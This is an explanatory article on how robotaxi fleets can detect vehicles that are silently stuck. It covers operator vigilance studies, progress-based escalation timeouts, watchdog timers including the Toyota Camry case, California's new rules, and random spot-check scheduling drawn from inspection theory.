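Vehicles spend some of their waiting time in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when the operator has not realised that a vehicle needs attention. If the vehicle has not asked for help and nothing else catches the problem first, this second wait is the detection delay.

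Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by asking 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience, to supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the people monitored progress and changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness if a drone needed attention while its operator was not busy with anything else. In one common case, the operator forgot about a drone and left it loitering at a holding point.

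Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 35.0 seconds for waits in a queue and 81.5 seconds for the interaction itself. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the number of drones one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

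Those averages are rough. Only three people used each of the four displays, individual waits varied enormously, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the 263.7-second figure doesn't predict how long a robotaxi operator would take to notice a stuck car. It still seems relevant that people with only four vehicles to look after lost far more time by not noticing a problem than by being busy with another one.

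The effect on the robotaxi example is large. If every case began with 4.4 unnoticed minutes, the fan-out would be:

42 ÷ (1 + 4.4) + 1 ≈ 9

If only one case in ten began that way, the average wait would be 0.44 minutes and the fan-out about 30. A company can therefore give each person 43 vehicles only if the vehicles report nearly all their problems themselves. That is reasonable if self-diagnosis works well, but it leaves people little time to handle the cases where self-diagnosis fails.

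### What 43 vehicles per person means

If the 70 assistants in the example fleet did nothing but watch, and divided their attention equally, each vehicle would get:

60 seconds ÷ 43 ≈ 1.4 seconds of attention per minute

Leaving out parked cars helps somewhat. With 1,500 vehicles on the road, each would get 2.8 seconds. Closer monitoring requires many more people:

| Vehicles per operator | Operators on duty for 3,000 vehicles | Attention per vehicle per minute |
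|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 60 seconds |
| 2 | 1,500 | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 750 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 6 seconds |
| 43 | 70 | 1.4 seconds |

Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four full-time employees. China's original ratio would therefore require about 4,200 employees for this fleet.

Feng's summary of the research is discouraging for the lower half of the table. She told NC State that remote operators monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. She adds that it matters which vehicles an operator is assigned, because two that are close together may both run into trouble when a third behaves erratically, leaving one person to handle two emergencies. Those findings concern close supervision, including timely intervention to prevent accidents. Finding stuck vehicles is easier, because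 most of them will still be stuck a minute later.

An operator might therefore take the vehicles in rotation. At 10 seconds each, a round of 43 takes about seven minutes. One look at a stationary car reveals little, so the operator needs a second look to see that it has not moved. A car that gets stuck at a random moment waits half a round for the first look, on average, and a full round for the second:

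1.5 × 430 seconds ≈ 11 minutes

Eleven minutes is a long time to block a road, but it is much better than blocking it indefinitely. A car driving in circles would be in a different place when the operator looked again, so the display would also have to show its recent path.

The calculation leaves no time for answering requests, which is the assistants' job. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance became significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each of the 43 vehicles asked for one minute of help per hour, those requests alone would keep the assistant busy 72% of the time.

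### How well people keep watching

Operators can miss signals even when their workload is light. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half hour it moved two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

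Later work has mostly confirmed this decline and complicated the explanation. A 2008 review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews concluded that keeping watch is hard and stressful mental work, so the problem is not simply that people have too little to do. Driving may not prevent the decline. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Cummings describes measuring people's brain activity while they drove a simulator for four hours. On average, it fell after about 20 minutes.

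Stuck vehicles are also much rarer than Mackworth's jumps. If 1.5 vehicles are silently stuck at any moment, the middle estimate from earlier, and each stays stuck for an hour, there are 36 cases a day across 70 posts, or about one for every four 12-hour shifts. People search less well when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers looking for a target in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

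People also stop checking machines that usually work, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers performed flying tasks while software monitored the engine gauges. When the software had been consistently reliable, they became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes, but they noticed failures efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. An assistant who answers requests and is supposed to watch the fleet in between has this kind of divided job.

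The best-known failure of monitoring in automated driving happened when one operator was responsible for one car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

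The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier, and it could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Koopman argues that it is unjust to blame an operator for mistakes that the system makes inevitable. A company that gave one person 43 vehicles and a duty to notice every problem would make such unjust blame likely.

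Tempe is a harsh test for this purpose, however, because the operator had a few seconds to prevent a death, whereas somebody looking for stuck vehicles has minutes. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, but a stuck robotaxi stays on the screen. If an operator overlooks 30% of stuck cars on each round, and each look is independent, only about 3% would still be missed after three rounds. The looks are probably not independent, since an operator who has decided that a car is in a queue will tend to decide the same again. A colleague taking over at the end of the shift might judge it differently.

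*What is worse than a back seat driver*, a review of research on remote vehicle operation, lists among the recurring problems fragmented attention and a reduced ability to intervene in time. It argues that companies should ask which remote jobs suit people, rather than which are technically feasible. By that standard, looking for vehicles that have been stuck for several minutes is a better job for a remote operator than preventing collisions.

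### Helping people notice

Shorter periods of watching are the most direct remedy. Mackworth found that performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts and must spend their breaks away from their workstations, and that the company runs a fatigue management programme and limits personal devices. Those conditions may be fine for people who answer requests, but they would be less suitable for people who spend 12 hours searching for trouble.

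A company could have assistants alternate between watching vehicles and answering requests instead of paying them to rest. Cummings and colleagues simulated the workload of a regional dispatch centre handling driverless vehicles and concluded that dispatchers might need to share tasks rather than specialise, so that nobody became bored and distracted. The simulations also indicated that even a small number of new tasks would probably overload a dispatcher working alone. In the example fleet, if half of the 70 assistants watched while the other half answered requests, each watcher would have 86 vehicles. The watchers would be better rested, but each vehicle would get half the attention it would get if all 70 watched.

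Alerts reduce the searching an operator has to do. A dashboard with each car's position and route could highlight any car that had got no nearer to its destination for five minutes, so the operator would only have to judge whether the delay was normal. Human judgement is most useful for this task, telling a slow queue from a row of parked cars. However, detection would depend on a timer, and an operator who trusts the alerts may stop looking at cars that have not set one off.

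Software that ranks vehicles by how likely they are to need attention avoids an all-or-nothing limit. Suppose it picked out the four most suspicious of an operator's 43 vehicles, so that each got 15 seconds of attention a minute. If a stuck car made the top four 90% of the time and the operator recognised 80% of those, the pair would find:

90% × 80% = 72%

Such help can also distract operators. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together and recommended changes to the schedule. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the busier session, their waits from lost awareness were significantly longer than those of people whose software armed and fired weapons automatically unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. But the more automatic display did not solve the problem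 either, since it was the one with the 36% loss of capacity.

A robotaxi operator could become absorbed in a ranking in the same way and watch only the top four of the 43 cars. A stuck car wrongly ranked as healthy would then be as hard to find as before, unless the operator sometimes looked further down the list.

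## The case for timeouts that escalate by themselves

An escalation timeout doesn't depend on a remote operator noticing that a vehicle has stopped making progress. It also works whatever the reason for the delay. Driving software can mistake parked cars for a queue, and so can an operator looking at that software's display, but a five-minute timer will still run out after five minutes without progress. A timer also works as well in the twelfth hour of a shift as in the first. One server can easily run 3,000 timers, while an operator with 43 vehicles has 1.4 seconds a minute for each.

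The timer can also run at an operations centre, which has the passenger's destination and receives the car's position, so it can calculate the remaining distance on its own map. The hypothetical on-board check missed 52.5% of stuck situations, mostly because the software had misinterpreted the scene. If a timer at the centre caught 90% of those missed cases, regardless of how the software had interpreted them, only about 5% of stuck situations would go unnoticed.

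Many trains have a dead man's handle, which the driver must keep holding. If the driver collapses and lets go, the train brakes. An escalation timeout likewise raises an alarm unless evidence of progress keeps arriving. A broken modem, a crashed computer and a car doing laps can all trigger it, provided that only evidence of progress, and not just movement, resets the timer.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

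A watchdog timer applies the idea of a heartbeat, the regular "I am alive" message, inside a single machine. A hardware circuit counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds, and healthy software resets the count before it reaches zero. If the software freezes, the count runs out and the circuit restarts the processor. An external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive, according to the documentation for CentOS, a version of Linux.

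Modern cars use more elaborate versions. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020) describes a program that supervises other programs. Engineers place checkpoints in the supervised software, which reports each time it reaches one. The manager then makes three kinds of check:

- Alive supervision covers software that runs periodically. If a planner should reach its checkpoint ten times a second, reaching it twice or fifty times is an error.
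- Deadline supervision covers software that runs at irregular times. Once an emergency-braking routine starts, for example, it must finish within its time limit.
- Logical supervision covers the order of events. If the software should plan a path, check it and then send steering commands, sending the commands without the check is an error even if the timing is perfect.

AUTOSAR added deadline and logical supervision in 2010, and in 2019 it extended deadline supervision to detect timeouts. A program can detect that a checkpoint came late by comparing its time with that of the previous one, but it needs a timeout to react if the checkpoint never comes.

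When the manager finds an error, it can let the faulty program handle it, shut down one part of the software, or restart the whole controller. These responses make sense for a crashed program but are less useful for a car that is lost.

### The watchdog in the Toyota case

A watchdog can run perfectly and still miss the failure it should catch. The best-known example comes from Bookout v. Toyota, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which the plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle of a 2005 Camry. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents the evidence of Michael Barr, an expert witness on embedded software who, with his team, had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in 2013. Toyota disputed that its software was at fault, and in 2011 a US government investigation assisted by NASA had found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration.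 Barr argued that NASA had not ruled one out and had lacked some of the facts.

According to Barr, the engine computer had 24 small programs, or tasks, that should all have been running at all times. One of them, which he calls Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open and wrote the figure to memory. Another task read that figure and moved the throttle. If Task X stopped running, the other task would keep using the last figure, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes meant to limit such faults.

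The watchdog should have caught this, but Barr found that a routine triggered by the processor's clock reset it at regular intervals. The routine kept resetting the watchdog even when Task X was dead.

His table of what happened when each task died, drawn from vehicle tests and analysis of the code, shows how little the watchdog covered:

| Result when one task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Watchdog restarted the computer | 1 |
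| Engine stalled for another reason | 4 |
| A fail-safe acted, but only after the driver changed pressure on a pedal | 4 |
| Not detected in at least one vehicle test | 15 |

In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after a software task stopped running, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr's remedy was for the watchdog to check every task, and he considered the 2005 Prius better in this respect. He also proposed that a separate monitoring chip, which the Camry already had, restart the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip had the inputs and memory it needed, so he put the extra cost per car at zero. The rule would work without identifying which task had stopped, because it compares what the driver wants with what the engine is doing. Comparing a passenger's destination with the car's position is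 the same kind of check.

### What should reset the timer

As in the Azure incidents, a heartbeat is evidence only about the part of the system that sends it, so something closer to the purpose of the trip has to reset the timer:

| What resets the timer | What the centre learns | Would the circling car trigger an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A message from the modem | The modem works | No |
| A message from the planner after each cycle | The planner is running | No |
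| A change of position | The car is moving | No |
| A new shortest distance to the destination | The car is advancing | Yes |

One weakness of the timer in the last row, discussed earlier, is that a car on a detour can also go several minutes without setting a new best. The timer also needs a reliable position estimate, because a car with a faulty one could appear to advance while standing still. A company would still want the simpler heartbeats, because a lost connection shows up in seconds, while a lack of progress takes minutes to detect.

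AUTOSAR's three checks can apply to whole trips. Alive supervision would require a regular sign of progress. Deadline supervision would start when a car requests help and require an answer within, say, 30 seconds. Logical supervision would check that the car stops, requests help, receives advice and moves on, in that order. It would catch a car that received advice but did not move, a case that an operations centre might otherwise count as closed.

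### Choosing the limit

A short limit finds stuck vehicles early but raises false alarms about ordinary stops. Suppose all 3,000 vehicles in the example fleet are on the road, which is the worst case, and each makes 30 ordinary stops an hour. Suppose also that the chance of a stop lasting longer than t seconds is exp(−t/30), so the average stop lasts 30 seconds. With a limit of T seconds:

false alarms per hour = 3,000 × 30 × exp(−T/30)

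| Limit | False alarms per hour | Per assistant per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | about 12,200 | 174 |
| 120 seconds | about 1,650 | 24 |
| 180 seconds | about 220 | 3 |
| 300 seconds | about 4 | 0.06 |

With a 120-second timeout, each of the 70 assistants would get a false alarm every two and a half minutes, which would make the alarm unusable. At 300 seconds, each would get one about every 17 hours. Every additional 69 seconds cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of ten.

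The best limit depends little on how often vehicles get stuck. Suppose a false alarm takes one minute of an assistant's time, and a minute that a stuck vehicle spends undetected counts the same. If 1.5 vehicles an hour get stuck without reporting it, a limit of about 350 seconds minimizes the total time lost. If 15 an hour do, the best limit is about 280 seconds. A company whose estimate of this rate was wrong by a factor of ten would therefore set the limit only about a minute too long or too short.

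This result depends on the formula for stops, which is too optimistic. It assumes that a car that has already stood for four minutes is just as likely to move in the next 30 seconds as one that has just stopped. On real roads, a four-minute stop usually has a lasting cause, such as a goods train, a raised bridge or a family loading suitcases. The number of stops therefore falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts, which statisticians call a long tail.

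A small change to the example shows the effect. Let 1% of stops come from such causes and last five minutes on average, with the same type of formula. The average over all stops rises only from 30 seconds to about 33. But with a 300-second limit, the false alarms increase from about 4 an hour to:

(89,100 × exp(−10)) + (900 × exp(−1)) ≈ 335

Nearly all false alarms come from the rare long stops. With 15 silently stuck vehicles an hour, the cheapest single limit is now about 12 minutes instead of under 5. A company should set its limit by looking at its longest ordinary stops, because a limit based on the average stop would be badly wrong.

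Setting different limits for different situations avoids many of these false alarms. Herbach and Fairfield's patent sets a timer according to what is holding the car up. Suppose software recognises 90% of the long stops and allows them 20 minutes, while everything else keeps the 300-second limit. False alarms then fall from 335 an hour to about 52, and the system still detects stuck vehicles in ordinary settings after five minutes.

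The risk is that a car will mistake parked cars for a queue and wait 20 minutes instead of five, which is bad but still limited. Information from outside the car can reduce this risk. Maps show railway crossings, cities publish road closures, and if three other robotaxis have driven past in the last five minutes, there probably isn't a queue.

### What happens after the alarm

One alarm is of little use if nobody responds to it. Escalation therefore works as a ladder, in which each step has its own time limit and leads to the next if the vehicle has still made no progress. The times here are illustrative:

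| Time without progress | Next step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The car plans a new route | The new plan relies on the same mistake |
| 5 minutes | A remote assistant gets an alert | The assistant is busy, or the car rejects the advice |
| 6 minutes, if nobody has answered | A second operator or a supervisor gets it | Both face the same backlog |
| 10 minutes | A roadside crew sets out | The crew is in the same traffic |
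| At once, if somebody is in danger | The company calls the emergency services | They have more urgent work |

The early steps can have short limits because their false alarms take up nobody's time. A two-minute limit would produce 1,650 needless alerts an hour if each went to a person, but an early step only makes the car recalculate its route. The company should still record these recalculations, because they can hide a recurring problem, much as Barr complained that restarting a Camry removed the evidence of a software fault. A car that replans its way out of trouble at the same junction every day may eventually get stuck there.

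A remote assistant who accepts an alert has not yet solved the problem, so the clock should stop only when the car makes progress again. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that during the San Francisco blackout assistants may have still been able to reach the cars, but the cars rejected all their advice. This is plausible because Waymo's cars can reject advice. If the ladder counted an answered request as a success, such a car would never move past the second step.

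When several alerts arrive at once, the order in which they are handled matters. Smith has observed companies with poor systems for sorting, assigning and passing on requests, and he suggests that a bad system could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain. This could happen if each car repeated its request every minute and each repeat joined the queue as a new item, since ten waiting cars would then produce a hundred items in ten minutes. A repeat should instead raise the priority of the existing request. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants may need to free one particular car before the cars behind it can move. According to SFCTA, Waymo told officials at a March 2026 hearing on the blackout that it was creating a triage system to prioritise operational problems.

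Roadside crews are too expensive to send on a timer alone. In the example with the long tail, about 120 ordinary stops an hour last more than ten minutes. Normally an assistant would have looked at each car by then and cancelled the crew. If the assistants were overwhelmed, the timer would send crews to cars that were just waiting at raised bridges. The last steps therefore need a person's approval or further evidence, such as a blocked lane. Even ordinary cases can take ten minutes. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that some Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, and that the problem took about that long to resolve with help from remote assistants.

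Emergency services are a poor final step for a car that is merely in the way. SFCTA reports that San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles. Smith says that first responders are effectively subsidising the industry. But nobody should wait ten minutes to call for help when a car is on railway tracks. Escalation should therefore depend on the danger as well as the time elapsed.

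### When nobody answers

An alert can go to everyone on the escalation list without getting an answer, so the car needs a default. It can wait where it is, carry on with the action its software ranks highest, or look for a safe place to stop. The default has to run on the vehicle itself, because nobody may be answering due to a network failure.

During the December 2025 blackout, some of Waymo's cars had to wait for people to confirm their decisions at dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed "more decisively".

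Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that the extra caution is no longer appropriate in some places and at some times, Axios reports. In those cases, she said, the car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even without an answer. It would still treat the junction as a four-way stop and give way to other traffic.

A rough calculation supports her. Let q be the probability that the car's preferred action is wrong, H the harm of a wrong action and w the further wait for an answer. Measuring H and w in minutes of blocked road, which is crude when somebody could be hurt, the car should proceed if:

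q × H < w

If q is 1 in 1,000 and H is 1,000 minutes, waiting is worthwhile for up to a minute. The car should therefore ask on an ordinary day, when an answer comes in seconds, and go in a blackout, when an answer might take ten minutes. But a blackout can also raise q, since police officers may be directing traffic by hand and pedestrians are harder to see. If q rises to 1 in 100, the break-even wait becomes ten minutes and the case for going is much weaker.

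Drutchas's rule also assumes that the car already has a plan worth trusting. That is true of a car waiting for confirmation before it takes its turn. But if the car cannot tell which lane some cones have closed, proceeding would mean guessing, and it needs to choose where to stop instead.

Smith has argued for years that SAE's definitions should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, below which a stop doesn't count. In his view, a car waiting for remote assistance is properly at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. A Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over, so the label would be awkward for a company that sells rides without a driver.

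A strict floor would be impossible to meet in some cases. A car with failed steering or traffic on all sides cannot pull over, and changing its level on paper would not help. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, because a human driver with broken steering would also stop in the lane. His standard would mainly affect cars that could get out of the way but wait for an answer instead.

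Waymo's change and Smith's floor are largely compatible, because both are meant to keep a car from standing in a junction while it waits for a reply. A reasonable default would combine them. Once the wait has become too long, the car would take a safe, ordinary action if one is available. Otherwise, it would use whatever ability it still has to leave the lane, while continuing to request help. A silently stuck car, however, has not requested help, so only a timer that measures progress would start this process.

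### The time limits in California's rules

California has put some of these time limits into law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, the state adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, with the emergency-response provisions in force from 1 July. The rules implement Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law on automated vehicles.

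California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for companies that want to run a commercial service. For Level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which includes robotaxis, a company must certify that:

- Staff with an awareness of the vehicle's situation pick up a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds.
- An emergency official standing near the vehicle can reach such staff through its two-way voice device, also within 30 seconds.
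- Staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which is an official's notice marking that area as off limits.

These limits address a real problem, since SFCTA says one reply from Waymo to city staff took almost an hour. But each limit starts running when an official calls or sends a message, not when a vehicle stops making progress, so somebody outside the company must notice the problem first.

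The geofencing rule requires a company only to direct vehicles already inside a zone to leave. A company can meet this requirement by sending the instruction within two minutes, even if a stuck car stays in front of the fire engine. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that vehicles inside the zone must exit. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned the regulation's wording with the 2024 law after commenters complained that the draft went further.

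California also requires a form of heartbeat. A company must have a system that uses a redundant communications network to continuously monitor the "status and functionality" of each driverless vehicle and its connection. The company must tell the department which data it monitors, and the department could then ask whether the data include progress towards the destination.

California has adopted a less strict version of Smith's minimum for where a vehicle may stop. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which supplies definitions for both sets of rules, sets no minimum for where a vehicle may stop to reach a minimal risk condition. But an applicant for a deployment permit must describe how a vehicle with a dangerous system failure would come to a controlled stop, including moving a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable".

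Companies that test vehicles without drivers must also send the state a monthly report of stoppages, or "vehicle immobilizations". This requirement takes effect 120 days after the regulations do. Applicants for a deployment permit must summarise those of the previous 12 months. The reports cover the place, the length of the stop, attempts to move the vehicle, and whether it stood on railway tracks or blocked an emergency vehicle. They also state whether several of the company's vehicles were blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another.

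However, the definition of an immobilization covers only stops in an active lane after which somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. It excludes a car that blocks a road for 40 minutes and then drives on after advice from an assistant, and a car that circles without stopping. The report gives the number of minutes before a person drove the vehicle away, but not when the company first knew about the stop. If it included that time, California could calculate the detection delay for every case.

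## The case for random spot checks

Timers and rankings can both miss a stuck vehicle, for example if a faulty position estimate makes it appear to be moving. Random spot checks depend on neither, and they give every vehicle a known chance of inspection, even if it has triggered no alarm.

Spot checks also let operators estimate what share of the fleet is silently stuck, which they cannot do by counting alarms. Because the vehicles are chosen at random, they are a fair sample, and the share of them found silently stuck can be used as the estimate.

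Engineers face the same problem with any equipment that can fail unnoticed. A standby electric generator, for example, may fail long before a power cut reveals the fault. Nakagawa (1980) calculates how often somebody must check it to keep that risk below a chosen limit. *Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2013) covers computer networks in which only test messages can reveal a broken link. It describes using a lightweight test to detect a failure, then more intensive tools to locate it. Spot checks could work the same way, with ten seconds to judge whether a vehicle is making progress and a longer look only if there is doubt.

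A single 10-second look is enough only if the display shows the car's track over the last ten minutes and how much its distance to the destination has changed.

### How long until somebody looks

If all 70 assistants in the example fleet did nothing but 10-second checks, they would complete 7 a second. The average time between checks of the same vehicle would be:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 7 checks per second ≈ 429 seconds

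In a fixed rotation, an assistant looks at each vehicle every 429 seconds. If a vehicle gets stuck at a random moment, the detection delay averages half that interval, or 214 seconds. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same half-interval rule for periodic checks of machines.

If software instead picks a vehicle at random for each check, ignoring all earlier picks, the average delay is the full 429 seconds. A vehicle that nobody has inspected for 20 minutes is no more likely to come up next than one inspected a moment ago. About 5% of vehicles wait more than three times as long as the average. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best schedule of this "memoryless" kind takes at most twice as long, on average, as the best schedule of any kind.

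A compromise is to check the whole fleet in a random order, then reshuffle it for the next round. A stuck vehicle then waits an average of 7/12 of a round for its next check, because one that gets stuck just after an early check may come late in the next round. Cohen and colleagues give half a round for this schedule, which seems slightly too low.

The assistants also have requests to answer, so a more realistic plan would give spot checks a tenth of their time, which makes every delay ten times as long:

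| Order of checks | Average delay, all of the assistants' time | Average delay, a tenth of their time | Longest delay, a tenth of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 214 seconds | 36 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Rotation reshuffled every round | 250 seconds | 42 minutes | 143 minutes |
| Independent random choice | 429 seconds | 71 minutes | No limit |

These figures assume that every check of a stuck vehicle succeeds. If a check succeeds with probability d, and each look is a fresh chance, the average delays become:

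fixed rotation: round × (1/d − 1/2)
random choice: round ÷ d

With a 71-minute round and d at 80%, checks in a fixed order take an average of 54 minutes to find a stuck vehicle, and random checks take 89. At 50%, the averages are 107 and 143 minutes, so random choice adds proportionally less delay when checks are unreliable. The formulas underestimate the delay if everyone who looks at the same scene misjudges it.

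### How much checking is worth the time

In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published an analysis of optimum checking procedures, which became the starting point for later work. Checks and undetected failures both cost money, so the aim is to find the schedule with the lowest total cost. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the mathematics by treating frequent checks as a continuous rate. This gives an explicit answer when the loss is proportional to the time a failure goes undetected.

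The same reasoning gives a rough answer for the example fleet. Let T be the average number of minutes between checks of one vehicle, and f the number of vehicles that get silently stuck per hour. Ten-second checks take 30,000 ÷ T minutes of the assistants' time per hour, and random checks leave vehicles stuck and undetected for a total of f × T minutes. If all minutes count equally, the total is lowest when:

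T = √(30,000 ÷ f)

If 1.5 vehicles an hour get silently stuck, assistants should check each vehicle about every 141 minutes, which would take the full time of 3.5 assistants. If 15 an hour get stuck, they should check every 45 minutes, which would take 11 assistants. Spending a tenth of the assistants' time on checks, equivalent to 7 people, is about right if 6 vehicles an hour get stuck.

A company that has never measured f doesn't know which of these cases it is in. Keller's paper also gives a minimax schedule for that situation, which keeps the worst possible outcome as mild as possible. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* extends the theory to checks that take time and can miss a failure, such as a 10-second look.

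The calculation ignores everyone else who might notice. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses systems that fail at one moment and show symptoms later, so that detection comes from an inspection or from the symptoms, whichever is first. For a robotaxi, the symptom might be a call from a passenger or the police. If such calls come after an average of S minutes, and both waits follow the same memoryless pattern, then with a 71-minute round:

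chance that a spot check comes first = S ÷ (S + 71)

At a busy junction where somebody calls after 30 minutes on average, the check comes first 30% of the time and cuts the average delay to 21 minutes. On a deserted street where a call takes four hours on average, the check comes first 77% of the time and cuts the average delay to 55 minutes. Spot checks are therefore most useful for an empty car that nobody else is likely to report.

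### When it pays to be unpredictable

A fixed rotation finds a stuck vehicle in half the time that random checks take. One advantage of random checks is that they cannot systematically miss failures that recur on a schedule. Suppose a rotation takes exactly an hour and reaches a particular car at ten past. If deliveries block that car's usual pick-up bay from half past until ten to every hour, the assistant always finds the car moving normally. A random check has a one in three chance of falling within those 20 minutes. Reshuffling the rotation also breaks the pattern, and with all the assistants checking, it adds only 36 seconds to the average delay.

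The other advantage of random checks is that the inspected party can't predict them. If ticket inspectors always board the same tram at the same stop, fare dodgers soon learn to avoid them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the mathematics of this problem to arms control in the 1960s and surveys its uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

A small version of a game devised by Dresher shows how it works. A regulator can visit a company once in the next two weeks, and the company would like to run one of those weeks with too few remote staff. It gains 1 if it gets away with this, loses 1 if the regulator catches it, and gets 0 if it follows the rules. Let p be the chance that the regulator visits in the first week. The company's average results are:

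- If it breaks the rule in the first week, it gets (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.
- If it waits, it gets p. A visit in the first week leaves it free to break the rule in the second. If there was no visit, it knows that one is coming and follows the rules.

The regulator does best by making these equal, which happens at p = 1/3. Tossing a coin to choose the week would be worse, because the company could wait and gain 1/2 on average instead of 1/3. After an early visit, the regulator has no visit left to deter the company.

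*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) solves longer versions of the game, in which the company can count the visits so far. It also shows that if the inspector can commit in advance to the right odds of inspection, the company obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain. A programme of random checks with no fixed end would never reach a point where the company knows that none remain.

Robotaxi breakdowns, however, do not depend on the inspection schedule. *Imperfect Inspection Games* points out that when a machine fails in a known pattern, the inspector has an ordinary optimisation problem and no opponent. The argument from inspection games therefore applies mainly to inspecting people, such as a company facing a regulator or an operations team whose bonus depends on a low count of stuck vehicles. For a company searching its own fleet, a reshuffled rotation is usually better.

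Picking vehicles independently at random has one practical advantage, which is that it requires no shared record of who checked what. Waymo runs four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Each could pick its own vehicles to check and carry on if another went offline.

### Measuring how often vehicles are silently stuck

Finding nothing is also informative. Suppose assistants make 3,000 independent random checks and find no silently stuck vehicle. If the true share of vehicle time spent silently stuck were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

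p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

This is an approximate 95% upper bound. If the true share were above 0.1%, or 3 vehicles in the example fleet, 3,000 checks would all come back clean less than one time in 20. If the assistants spent a tenth of their time on those checks, they would finish in 71 minutes.

The earlier estimates for the example fleet ranged from 0.15 to 15 silently stuck vehicles. If the true figure were 15, the first 3,000 checks would find about 15 cases. If it were 0.15, a full day of about 60,000 checks would find about 3. One day of spot checks could replace most of that uncertainty with a measurement. This is perhaps the best argument for doing them.

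Checks on a quiet Tuesday provide little information about a power cut, so the checks must continue through different hours, seasons and emergencies. If assistants checked only when they had no requests to answer, they would stop checking during the worst incidents, and the estimate would be too low. If checks catch only 80% of stuck vehicles, the 0.1% bound rises to 0.125%.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real cases are rare. Assistants would make about 2,500 checks an hour. If they wrongly judged 1 healthy vehicle in 1,000 to be stuck, they would report about 20 false cases every eight hours. With an average of 0.15 vehicles actually stuck, they would find one real case in the same period. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before it counts.

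Assistants' attention may also fade, since at that rate only 1 check in 20,000 would show a silently stuck vehicle. An assistant making 36 checks an hour could go 46 twelve-hour shifts without seeing one. The company could mix in recordings of vehicles that it knows were stuck. These would keep assistants alert and let the company measure d, the share of stuck vehicles that a check catches.

Vehicles for spot checks must be selected from a list of every vehicle on the road, not just those currently connected. A car with a broken modem should stay on the list. If it is selected and no picture arrives, the assistant has found a problem.

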